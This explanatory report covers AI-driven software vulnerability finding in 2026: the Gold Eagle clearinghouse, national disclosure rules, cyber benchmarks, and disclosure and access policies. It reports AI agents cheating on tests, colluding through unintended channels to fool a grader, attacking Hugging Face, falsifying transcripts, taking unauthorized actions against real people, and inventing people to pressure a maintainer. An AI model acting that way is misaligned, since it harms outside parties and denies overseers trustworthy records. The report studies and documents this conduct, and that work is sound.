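On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse must find and validate flaws, help decide which patches come first, and coordinate searches so that people don't scan the same software twice. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. A separate clause required the White House budget office to look for grant money that could go to developers of AI flaw-finding tools.

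The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. Its announcement names the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA and the Pentagon, but no companies. SC Media reported that Anthropic was expected to participate (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Officials told The Record that the project would use Mythos to search for flaws and that government and industry engineers would work together on fixes (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The month before, the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline for a few weeks over security concerns.

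SC Media points out that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix flaws. The published rules mostly cover how reports are handled. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), the software screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, an online platform where finders, software makers and officials discuss unpatched flaws.

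Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built VINCE for its CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated disclosures for decades. CISA planned to open its own successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, on September 17. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, finders must send all CISA reports through VINCE-NT after November 17.

The White House wrote in July that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much the project would achieve. There don't seem to be any public figures yet on flaws received, validated or patched. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because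 otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped."

Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would be valuable, but she doubts it can coordinate searches worldwide, since researchers outside it will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that validation matters less than it did, because people using Mythos and similar models have become better at weeding out false alarms. He sees more use in telling infrastructure operators which flaws affect them and what they can do. For example, a water utility that can't patch its pump controller for months might be advised to disconnect it from the internet until then.

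Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle. Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws. He would rather the government rebuild that agency after its staff cuts. The Treasury has less experience with software flaws than CISA, though large banks were among the first users of Mythos. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have also started clearinghouses, so someone who finds a flaw may now have to work out whom to tell first.

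A central database of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for hackers, as Moussouris warns and as the Shadow Brokers' theft showed. How much a thief could take depends on how fast the staff work. If 100 valid reports arrive each day and each flaw takes ten days to patch, the database holds about 1,000 unpatched flaws at any time. If patching takes two months, it holds about 6,000. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center can't afford enough analysts for a program of this size. More analysts would speed up repairs, which would leave fewer flaws to steal.

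### May the government use a reported flaw?

The order gives the NSA a consulting role in Gold Eagle, and the NSA also looks for flaws to use against foreign targets. Neither the order nor the White House announcement includes a rule on whether an agency may use a reported flaw for hacking. The lack of a rule isn't evidence that any agency has done so.

The closest public rule is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A senior official told The Record that the Act makes Gold Eagle possible. Federal agencies may use information that companies share under the Act only for certain purposes, including protecting computers, preventing deaths or serious economic harm, and prosecuting some crimes. Spying on a foreign government isn't one of the permitted purposes. But an agency might still argue that breaking into a hostile group's server protects American computers, so the Act may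 not rule out every hacking operation.

The Act also may not cover everything companies send to Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to check this and suggests that contracts could fill any gaps. The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Its limits would still apply to information companies had shared before then.

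An explicit ban on offensive use would probably help Gold Eagle more than it would hurt the NSA. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the project's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Companies with customers abroad have particular reason to worry about offensive use. The NSA would lose little, since a flaw that a software maker is about to fix won't stay useful for long.

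Enforcing the ban would be harder, because the NSA could find the same flaw with its own AI tools. The government could require the agency to log its own discoveries before it sees any reports from the clearinghouse, so that an inspector could check which came first.

### Britain and China

GCHQ published Britain's equities process in 2018. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies assess each flaw first, and difficult cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm. Like the American board, British officials start from a presumption that a flaw should be disclosed, and they review the flaws they keep secret at least once a year. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process.

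Britain exempts from its own review flaws in software that the maker no longer supports and flaws that an ally has already reviewed and shared. An American decision to keep a flaw secret can therefore replace a British one, even though the American board may not know how many British hospitals run the software.

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, usually long before a fix is ready. The rule also forbids anyone from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. When an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company discovered the Log4j flaw later that year, he told the software's American maintainers first. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the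 flaw to the government.

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Ones the government finds or buys | Ones the intelligence agencies find | Ones companies learn of in their own products |
| Starting position | Tell the software's maker | Tell the software's maker | Tell the ministry within 48 hours |
| Who can decide to keep a flaw | Board of ten agencies | Board led by GCHQ | No published process |
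| Review of kept flaws | Every year | At least every year | No published process |

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced the reports and found that the ministry shares its database with China's national computer emergency team. The team's partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security and a security company that has worked with military hackers. Under a separate voluntary program, 151 companies were supplying the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 flaws a year.

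This shows that China's hackers could get the flaws, but not how often they use them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups had used more zero-days in the rule's first year, and thought the rule was a likely cause. The timing fits that explanation, though Chinese groups could also have found more flaws themselves.

AI makes the 48-hour deadline more valuable to the Chinese state. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks on average to patch, so the ministry would typically know about one for at least 12 days before the fix came out. The state's hackers would then also have the time users take to install the fix. The ministry could even learn of flaws that American public money helped to find, because a manufacturer that sells equipment in China may have to pass on the reports it receives.

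## How is a model's hacking ability measured?

How long a government can keep a flaw to itself depends partly on how good other people's AI models are at finding it. AI companies and government institutes test models for hacking ability, and a high score can delay a release or lead to extra safeguards. The tests range from small puzzles to simulated company networks. More realistic tests give better evidence about real attacks, but they take more work to build and run.

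### From puzzles to people

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, which are much smaller than the team contests at DEF CON. The tester hides a short piece of text, called a flag, in a small program or website, and the model has to break in and read it. A model that solves most of these puzzles can apply many hacking techniques to something built to be hacked. It may still fail on a large program or an attack that takes many connected steps.

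Scores on these puzzles rose quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on Cybench, a public set of puzzles, went from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later.

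Reproducing known flaws is harder because it involves real software. The benchmark SEC-bench Pro requires a model to search the JavaScript engines of two web browsers (the parts that run programs inside web pages) for 183 confirmed flaws and supply an input that demonstrates each one. A high score shows that the model can work with large, unfamiliar code, but an attacker may not be able to use the results because many crashes can't be exploited. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of some of the flaws.

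ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The model gets a short description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and earns credit for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. A high score suggests that attackers with the model could turn many published fixes into attacks before slow organizations install them. But the test doesn't measure whether the model can find flaws, and it runs V8 outside a full browser. A real attacker would also have to get past the browser's other defenses.

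A cyber range is a simulated network that the model attacks over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step path to a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model that succeeds can plan and carry out a long attack without help. However, the model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

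None of these tests includes a person, although most attackers are people who use AI as a tool. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps them. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare how many people succeed. A big difference is direct evidence that the model makes people more capable, but such trials are slow and need many volunteers. With only 20 people in each group, if 2 succeed without the model and 6 succeed with it, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. Volunteers may also get less out of a model than a criminal who has practiced with it for months.

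Uplift trials play a larger part in assessing biological risk than in assessing hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions laboratory uplift studies in its biological assessment, but describes its cyber assessment as a combination of automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. AISI has developed a way to measure how models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

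The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Once the weights were public, nobody would be able to withdraw the model. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint findings on July 23 and updated them on August 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with the most capable American models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking as of June.

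| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, attempts that reached the end | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi could score 32 percent on ExploitBench without fully exploiting any flaw because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate milestones. Its average on The Last Ones includes one attempt that completed all 32 steps, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps.

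The institutes concluded that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Many of the organizations that patch late would fit that description. But the institutes also note that The Last Ones is easier than a real network because it has no active defenders or defensive tools, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a path to the target.

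Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in ten could reflect a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Kimi's failure to fully exploit any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws is stronger evidence, though it could still fully exploit up to about 7 percent of similar flaws.

The institutes also place models on a common scale of overall hacking ability, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

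odds multiplier = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91 percent of the time. Kimi's position on this scale is more uncertain than the others' because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes say they ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi was hosted, and they call all the results preliminary.

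The evaluators tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the most those models could do. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of the tests. An ordinary attacker can therefore use nearly all of Kimi's ability but only part of the American models', so the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores.

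### Tests that have become too easy

AISI's newest published results on its two ranges come from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the Kimi assessment. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower appears to be the seven-step attack on an industrial control system in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and by August four publicly released closed models had solved that range.

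The earlier version of Mythos Preview hadn't completed Cooling Tower. A company can therefore improve a model substantially without renaming it, so an evaluation may be out of date soon after publication.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them.

| Test | Latest results | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's basic puzzles | All leading models solve them | Yes |
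| AISI's longest puzzles (8 hours or more for an expert) | Mythos Preview solved all six every time | Yes, for the best models |
| OpenAI's internal puzzles and CVE-Bench | OpenAI retired both | Yes |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% | Yes, for the best models |
| The Last Ones | Best model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts | Nearly |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | No |

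According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, leading models have fully solved the basic puzzles since at least February 2026. ExploitBench remained a useful test for only a little longer. In July it clearly separated Kimi from the American models, but less than two months later Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting.

That result may exaggerate Astra's ability. OpenAI counts a flaw as fully exploited if any of five attempts succeeds, and some of the flaws date from 2023, so Astra may have learned about them in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and used that to take control. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered during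 the test, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. This test seems better than the original, but it will also become less reliable as newer models are trained on data that includes these flaws.

### From scores to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could cause severe harm, including hacking. The top two levels are High and Critical, and each requires its own safeguards. A model is Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems in real use. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

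OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early tests of Astra couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Besides the benchmark results, experts had seen Astra use previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system.

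OpenAI released Astra two days later. A Critical rating therefore allows release, but only with safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, and limiting who can use its most advanced hacking abilities.

The wording of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold leaves room for judgment, because OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a hardened target has to be. In biology, it compares some scores with a number, such as the 31 percent it estimates a virologist at the 80th percentile would get on a troubleshooting test. The cyber threshold has no such number, and it would be hard to choose one because most benchmarks are saturated.

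Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on written risk reports. The version that took effect on July 8 has rules for publishing these reports, removing sensitive parts and having outsiders review them. It was the policy's fifth version of the year, and Anthropic had revised one of the thresholds in May. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to identify a model before it reaches one.

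The company that writes the threshold also decides whether its own model has crossed it, and it can change the wording after seeing early results, though frequent revisions make sense when models change so quickly. OpenAI's definition of Critical stayed the same between the first warning about Astra and its release. OpenAI now plans to revise the whole framework, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

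### Why a score can be too low

A model may fail a test because the testers stopped it too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of the institute's puzzles were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and that no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

AISI's main measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the number of hours a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. It depends heavily on the token budget. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

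A small token budget also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. In February, AISI used the smaller budget to estimate that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the trend for models from the past year was about 60 percent steeper. If the 4.7-month trend were 60 percent steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. A government that plans its defenses around the slower trend could be badly unprepared.

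Grading errors can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI added a second check after finding that SEC-bench Pro's public grader couldn't accurately trace the cause of some flaws, which capped scores.

A model might also recognize a test and behave differently. In April, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. OpenAI reports that its monitors probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform secretly. These findings make a low score on a hacking test less reassuring, though neither shows that a model has deliberately failed one.

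### Why a score can be too high

Models sometimes cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

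AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has raised the scores. Reviewing by hand takes time and gets harder as models improve. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating significantly affected the results.

Testing on undefended targets inflates a model's measured hacking ability more than cheating does. AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. If a real network had a 5 percent chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the intruder would get through all of them unnoticed only 19 percent of the time. A model that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts on the undefended range would then succeed about 14 percent of the time. The effect could be smaller, because a careful model could try to avoid alarms and a poorly staffed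 company might ignore them. AISI is working on ranges with active defenses.

This objection applies less to Astra's expert-led tests, which used hardened software. The tests showed that Astra could get past a browser's built-in defenses, but not whether a security team monitoring a network would have noticed.

### Repair is mostly missing

ExploitBench, SEC-bench Pro and the two ranges measure how well a model finds or exploits flaws, but not whether it can fix them. If a new model's score doubles, attackers and defenders may both have gained, but the score doesn't show who gained more.

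One reason for the gap is that patches are hard to grade automatically, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed. A fairer test would give a model the same flaws twice, once to exploit and once to repair, and have experts review the patches. If a model exploited 20 of 41 flaws and correctly repaired 30, the two scores could at least be compared directly. The test still wouldn't measure how long the repairs take to install, which might be months at a hospital.

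AISI has run one test from the defender's side, on its own research platform. A leading model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other people's data, and the tokens cost less than £150. AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed the route. This is good evidence that a model can help defenders find weaknesses, but like the earlier tests, the exercise was not about fixing them.

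### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, another benchmark in which models build exploits from known flaws. The evaluation led to a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about 700 of the agents took part.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to tasks that were accidentally impossible because the assigned flaw could not be exploited. Some agents with these tasks looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files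 in five days.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it, so they organized large projects to fool the grader. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, even though they recognized the attack was outside their task. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were trying to beat.

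The agents also tampered with some of the records that investigators later relied on. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small. This is a problem for any evaluation in which people judge a model by reading its records.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential details, though Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

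OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its tests. It now monitors training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for those runs. It also built a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But a model that behaves well in one simulation can evidently still misbehave in another. In September, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

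*Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar incident at AISI two weeks after OpenAI's. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and isn't sure to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional.

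The agents at AISI could reach the internet without escaping, because AISI had given them access so that they could work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding monitors that can block an agent during a test. These precautions make another attack less likely, but they could also lower scores, because an agent that can't download tools or look things up may do worse than it would in a criminal's hands.

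## What should be published, and who should get access first?

A company whose model finds thousands of software flaws and an institute that tests how well the model can attack both have to decide what to make public. Publishing a flaw puts the users of one program at risk until they install a fix. Releasing a tool that finds flaws affects every program the tool can search, and nobody can take it back. Announcing that a model can find flaws can show attackers which model to use and rival states what is possible, though it gives no one a new ability.

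### The 90-day wait

Someone who reports a flaw through coordinated disclosure usually promises to keep it private for 90 days, as Barograph's researcher did. The deadline is a compromise between publishing immediately, which would help attackers before anyone had a fix, and setting no deadline, which would let a software maker ignore the report for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized the 90-day deadline.

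According to The Decoder, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, thinks this practice rests on four assumptions that no longer hold: that probably nobody else has found the flaw, that anyone who does will take their time, that the software maker has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into an exploit.

Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in 2017 that other people rediscover up to 20 percent of flaws within a year. At 20 percent, a rough calculation puts the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw within 90 days at about 5 percent. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, that chance would be about 16 percent, and the finder would have to cut the 90-day wait to 30 days to bring it back to about 5 percent.

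The two PHP flaws of October 2026 are an example of such overlap. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz independently found both. OpenAI and its partners spent two months preparing fixes and protections, and an attacker could also have found the flaws in that time.

Google and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026. OpenAI has no fixed deadline.

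| | Google's Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | No fixed time |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Usually waits for the maintainer's consent |
| After a patch | No extra wait | About 30 days before full technical details | Usually waits for the maintainer's consent |
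| If attackers already use the flaw | Separate Google policy | 7 days | May publish without consent |

Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* why Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a fix. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait creates a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

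Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing the full write-up, but it is shortening the wait from 45 days to 30. Project Zero is probably right about skilled attackers with good AI models. But a thrill seeker who runs other people's tools may need the full write-up, so the wait could still protect some organizations that patch slowly.

Under Project Zero's new rule, how long users have to install a fix before the details are published depends on how quickly the software maker releases it. If the fix takes two weeks, users have 76 days under a 90-day deadline and 16 days under a 30-day one. On Lohn and Jackson's patching curve, about 41 percent of machines would have the fix by publication under the 90-day deadline, but only about 11 percent under the 30-day one.

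Software makers that Google consulted also warned that they might fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones, and that a company unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Google is therefore shortening the period in steps. It also gives all flaws the same deadline, because attackers are at least as likely to discover a mild flaw as a severe one. Anthropic allows more time for milder flaws, which helps maintainers decide what to fix first.

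Shorter deadlines don't give maintainers more capacity to fix flaws. Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it knows of serious flaws that are past the existing 90-day deadline, and that it is giving their maintainers 30 more days before it publishes them. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

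Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22 still had no known patch in early November, so strictly enforcing the 90-day deadline would probably have exposed many flaws that attackers could still use. Anthropic tries to limit the burden on maintainers by suggesting patches where it can and agreeing on a pace with them before sending a large batch.

The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to them. The gap could be large, since most of Anthropic's reports have gone to maintainers without outside review.

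OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) leaves more to the maintainer. OpenAI normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it may go ahead if the maintainer doesn't respond or fails to act diligently. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI later used its experience with PHP to draw up a five-stage response plan, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Leaving these decisions to maintainers is easier on volunteers than a deadline, but outsiders will find it harder to notice that a flaw has gone unfixed for a year.

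### When a hint is enough

All of these policies assume that a secret lasts until someone chooses to publish it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language's compiler, argues that it often won't. Open-source developers commonly discuss a patch in public before they release it. In a case that Willison (2026) summarizes, a website began receiving suspicious probes about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. The developers would normally have discussed the patch for a few days and released it within a week or two.

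Websites receive automated probes all the time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that anyone had read the patch. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence. He gave his AI agents only a rough idea of the flaw, and they found it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available". When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

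A researcher at the security company Radware got a similar result. In an isolated lab, he gave an AI agent a short public notice about a different flaw, with no demonstration code, and had a working exploit within a couple of hours. He cautions that this was a single experiment. The two cases don't show how often a hint is enough to build an exploit, but they suggest that a maintainer should treat a public patch as an announcement of the flaw.

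Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). That is hard for projects like rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters contained something worth looking at. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, so he releases fixes without waiting for one.

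Developers can write patches in private and publish them only when the release is ready. But this keeps most volunteers from helping, and an overloaded team is more likely to leak something by accident. The curl project no longer keeps its less serious flaws secret. Some Linux developers have traditionally fixed flaws in public without mentioning that they affect security. This works only if nobody examines every change, and an AI model can examine them all cheaply.

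Google may also be giving attackers a small hint. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish the affected product's name, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice contains no technical details, and attackers already search popular products for flaws. But if the product is an obscure program like Barograph, an attacker could learn from the name alone where to point an AI model.

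### Proving a discovery without describing it

A finder can publish a cryptographic commitment to show that she knew of a flaw without giving any such hint. The commitment relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find a second text that gives the same string.

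Suppose Barograph's researcher wants credit for her discovery but doesn't want to help attackers. She writes her report m, adds a long random number r, and publishes only

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function and c is the commitment. The random number prevents people from testing guesses such as "missing length check in Barograph" until one matches. Once the fix is out, she publishes r and m. Anyone can run the calculation, see that it gives c, and conclude that she had the report when c first appeared.

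Anthropic does something similar in its public ledger, where each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. There are 2^512 possible hashes, so two different reports will not share one by accident. The entry shows the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

A commitment doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the finder was first, since someone else may have known of it and published nothing. The dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash appeared, so an outsider can only be sure that the hash existed by the day somebody independent saved a copy. A finder could also commit to hundreds of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger and marking them as such.

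The ledger also lets outsiders check whether Anthropic meets its own deadlines. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten findings that were past 90 days and still unpublished about three weeks after the ledger opened. Another 168 were due in the following month.

If the NSA logged its own discoveries this way, an inspector could check the date of any one flaw without seeing the rest of the agency's stockpile.

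### Releasing the tools

DARPA required the AI Cyber Challenge finalists to publish their systems. The public had paid for them, small projects can't afford to build their own, and other researchers could inspect the code, correct it and combine the best parts. The argument against release is that criminals can use the same programs as maintainers to find crashes, and don't have to report what they find.

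The release probably helped neither attackers nor defenders much at first, because hardly anyone outside the teams could run the systems. The OSS-CRS framework has since made parts of them usable by both groups.

The software around a model, called a harness, may also matter more than it seemed to in 2025. A harness lets the model run tools, remember earlier work and follow a long plan. Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, describes how the security researcher Niels Provos used one with ordinary commercial models to reproduce some of Mythos's findings. The company AISLE says it has matched or exceeded Mythos on some open-source code with widely available models. If a good harness makes up for a weaker model, publishing one gives attackers a tool that works better whenever a better model comes out.

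But DARPA's systems are only a few of many. Capital One has released an open-source tool for finding flaws, and Cisco has published a design that any organization can use to build a harness. So withholding the finalists' code would have denied attackers little, and maintainers would have lost free tools for finding flaws and testing patches.

The timing of release deserves more thought for a future tool that strangers could run easily. A funder could pay the builders to run it on the most important open-source software first and publish it six months later, after maintainers had fixed the vulnerabilities it found.

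### Who gets the strongest models

Developers can withhold a model from attackers more easily than they can withhold a published tool, as long as they keep the model on their own servers. Differential access can be mild or severe.

| Approach | Who can use the model | Suitable for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Almost anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Lower-risk abilities | Attackers can use it too |
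| Manage access | Vetted users, whom the developer monitors | Medium-risk abilities | Vetting is slow and costly |
| Deny by default | A few selected defenders | Abilities close to a state's | Most defenders get no direct access |

The developer also has to decide which defenders get access first. A browser maker can use a powerful model safely, and its fixes reach hundreds of millions of people. A water utility with one technician may need help more urgently, but would struggle to use the model or keep it secure. The developer or a government could instead run the model and test the utility's defenses as a service.

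Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 came close to denying access by default. OpenAI's approach is closer to managed access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Blue and Red tiers for approved defenders and a version of GPT-5.6 that refuses fewer requests from authorized researchers. Anthropic also has a program that loosens Claude's safeguards for security professionals whose work it has verified.

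The best argument for Anthropic's choice is that almost everyone uses software from its first partners. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the clinic has never heard of Mythos. But it benefits only after it installs the fix, and nobody in the program was likely to search the clinic's own booking system for flaws.

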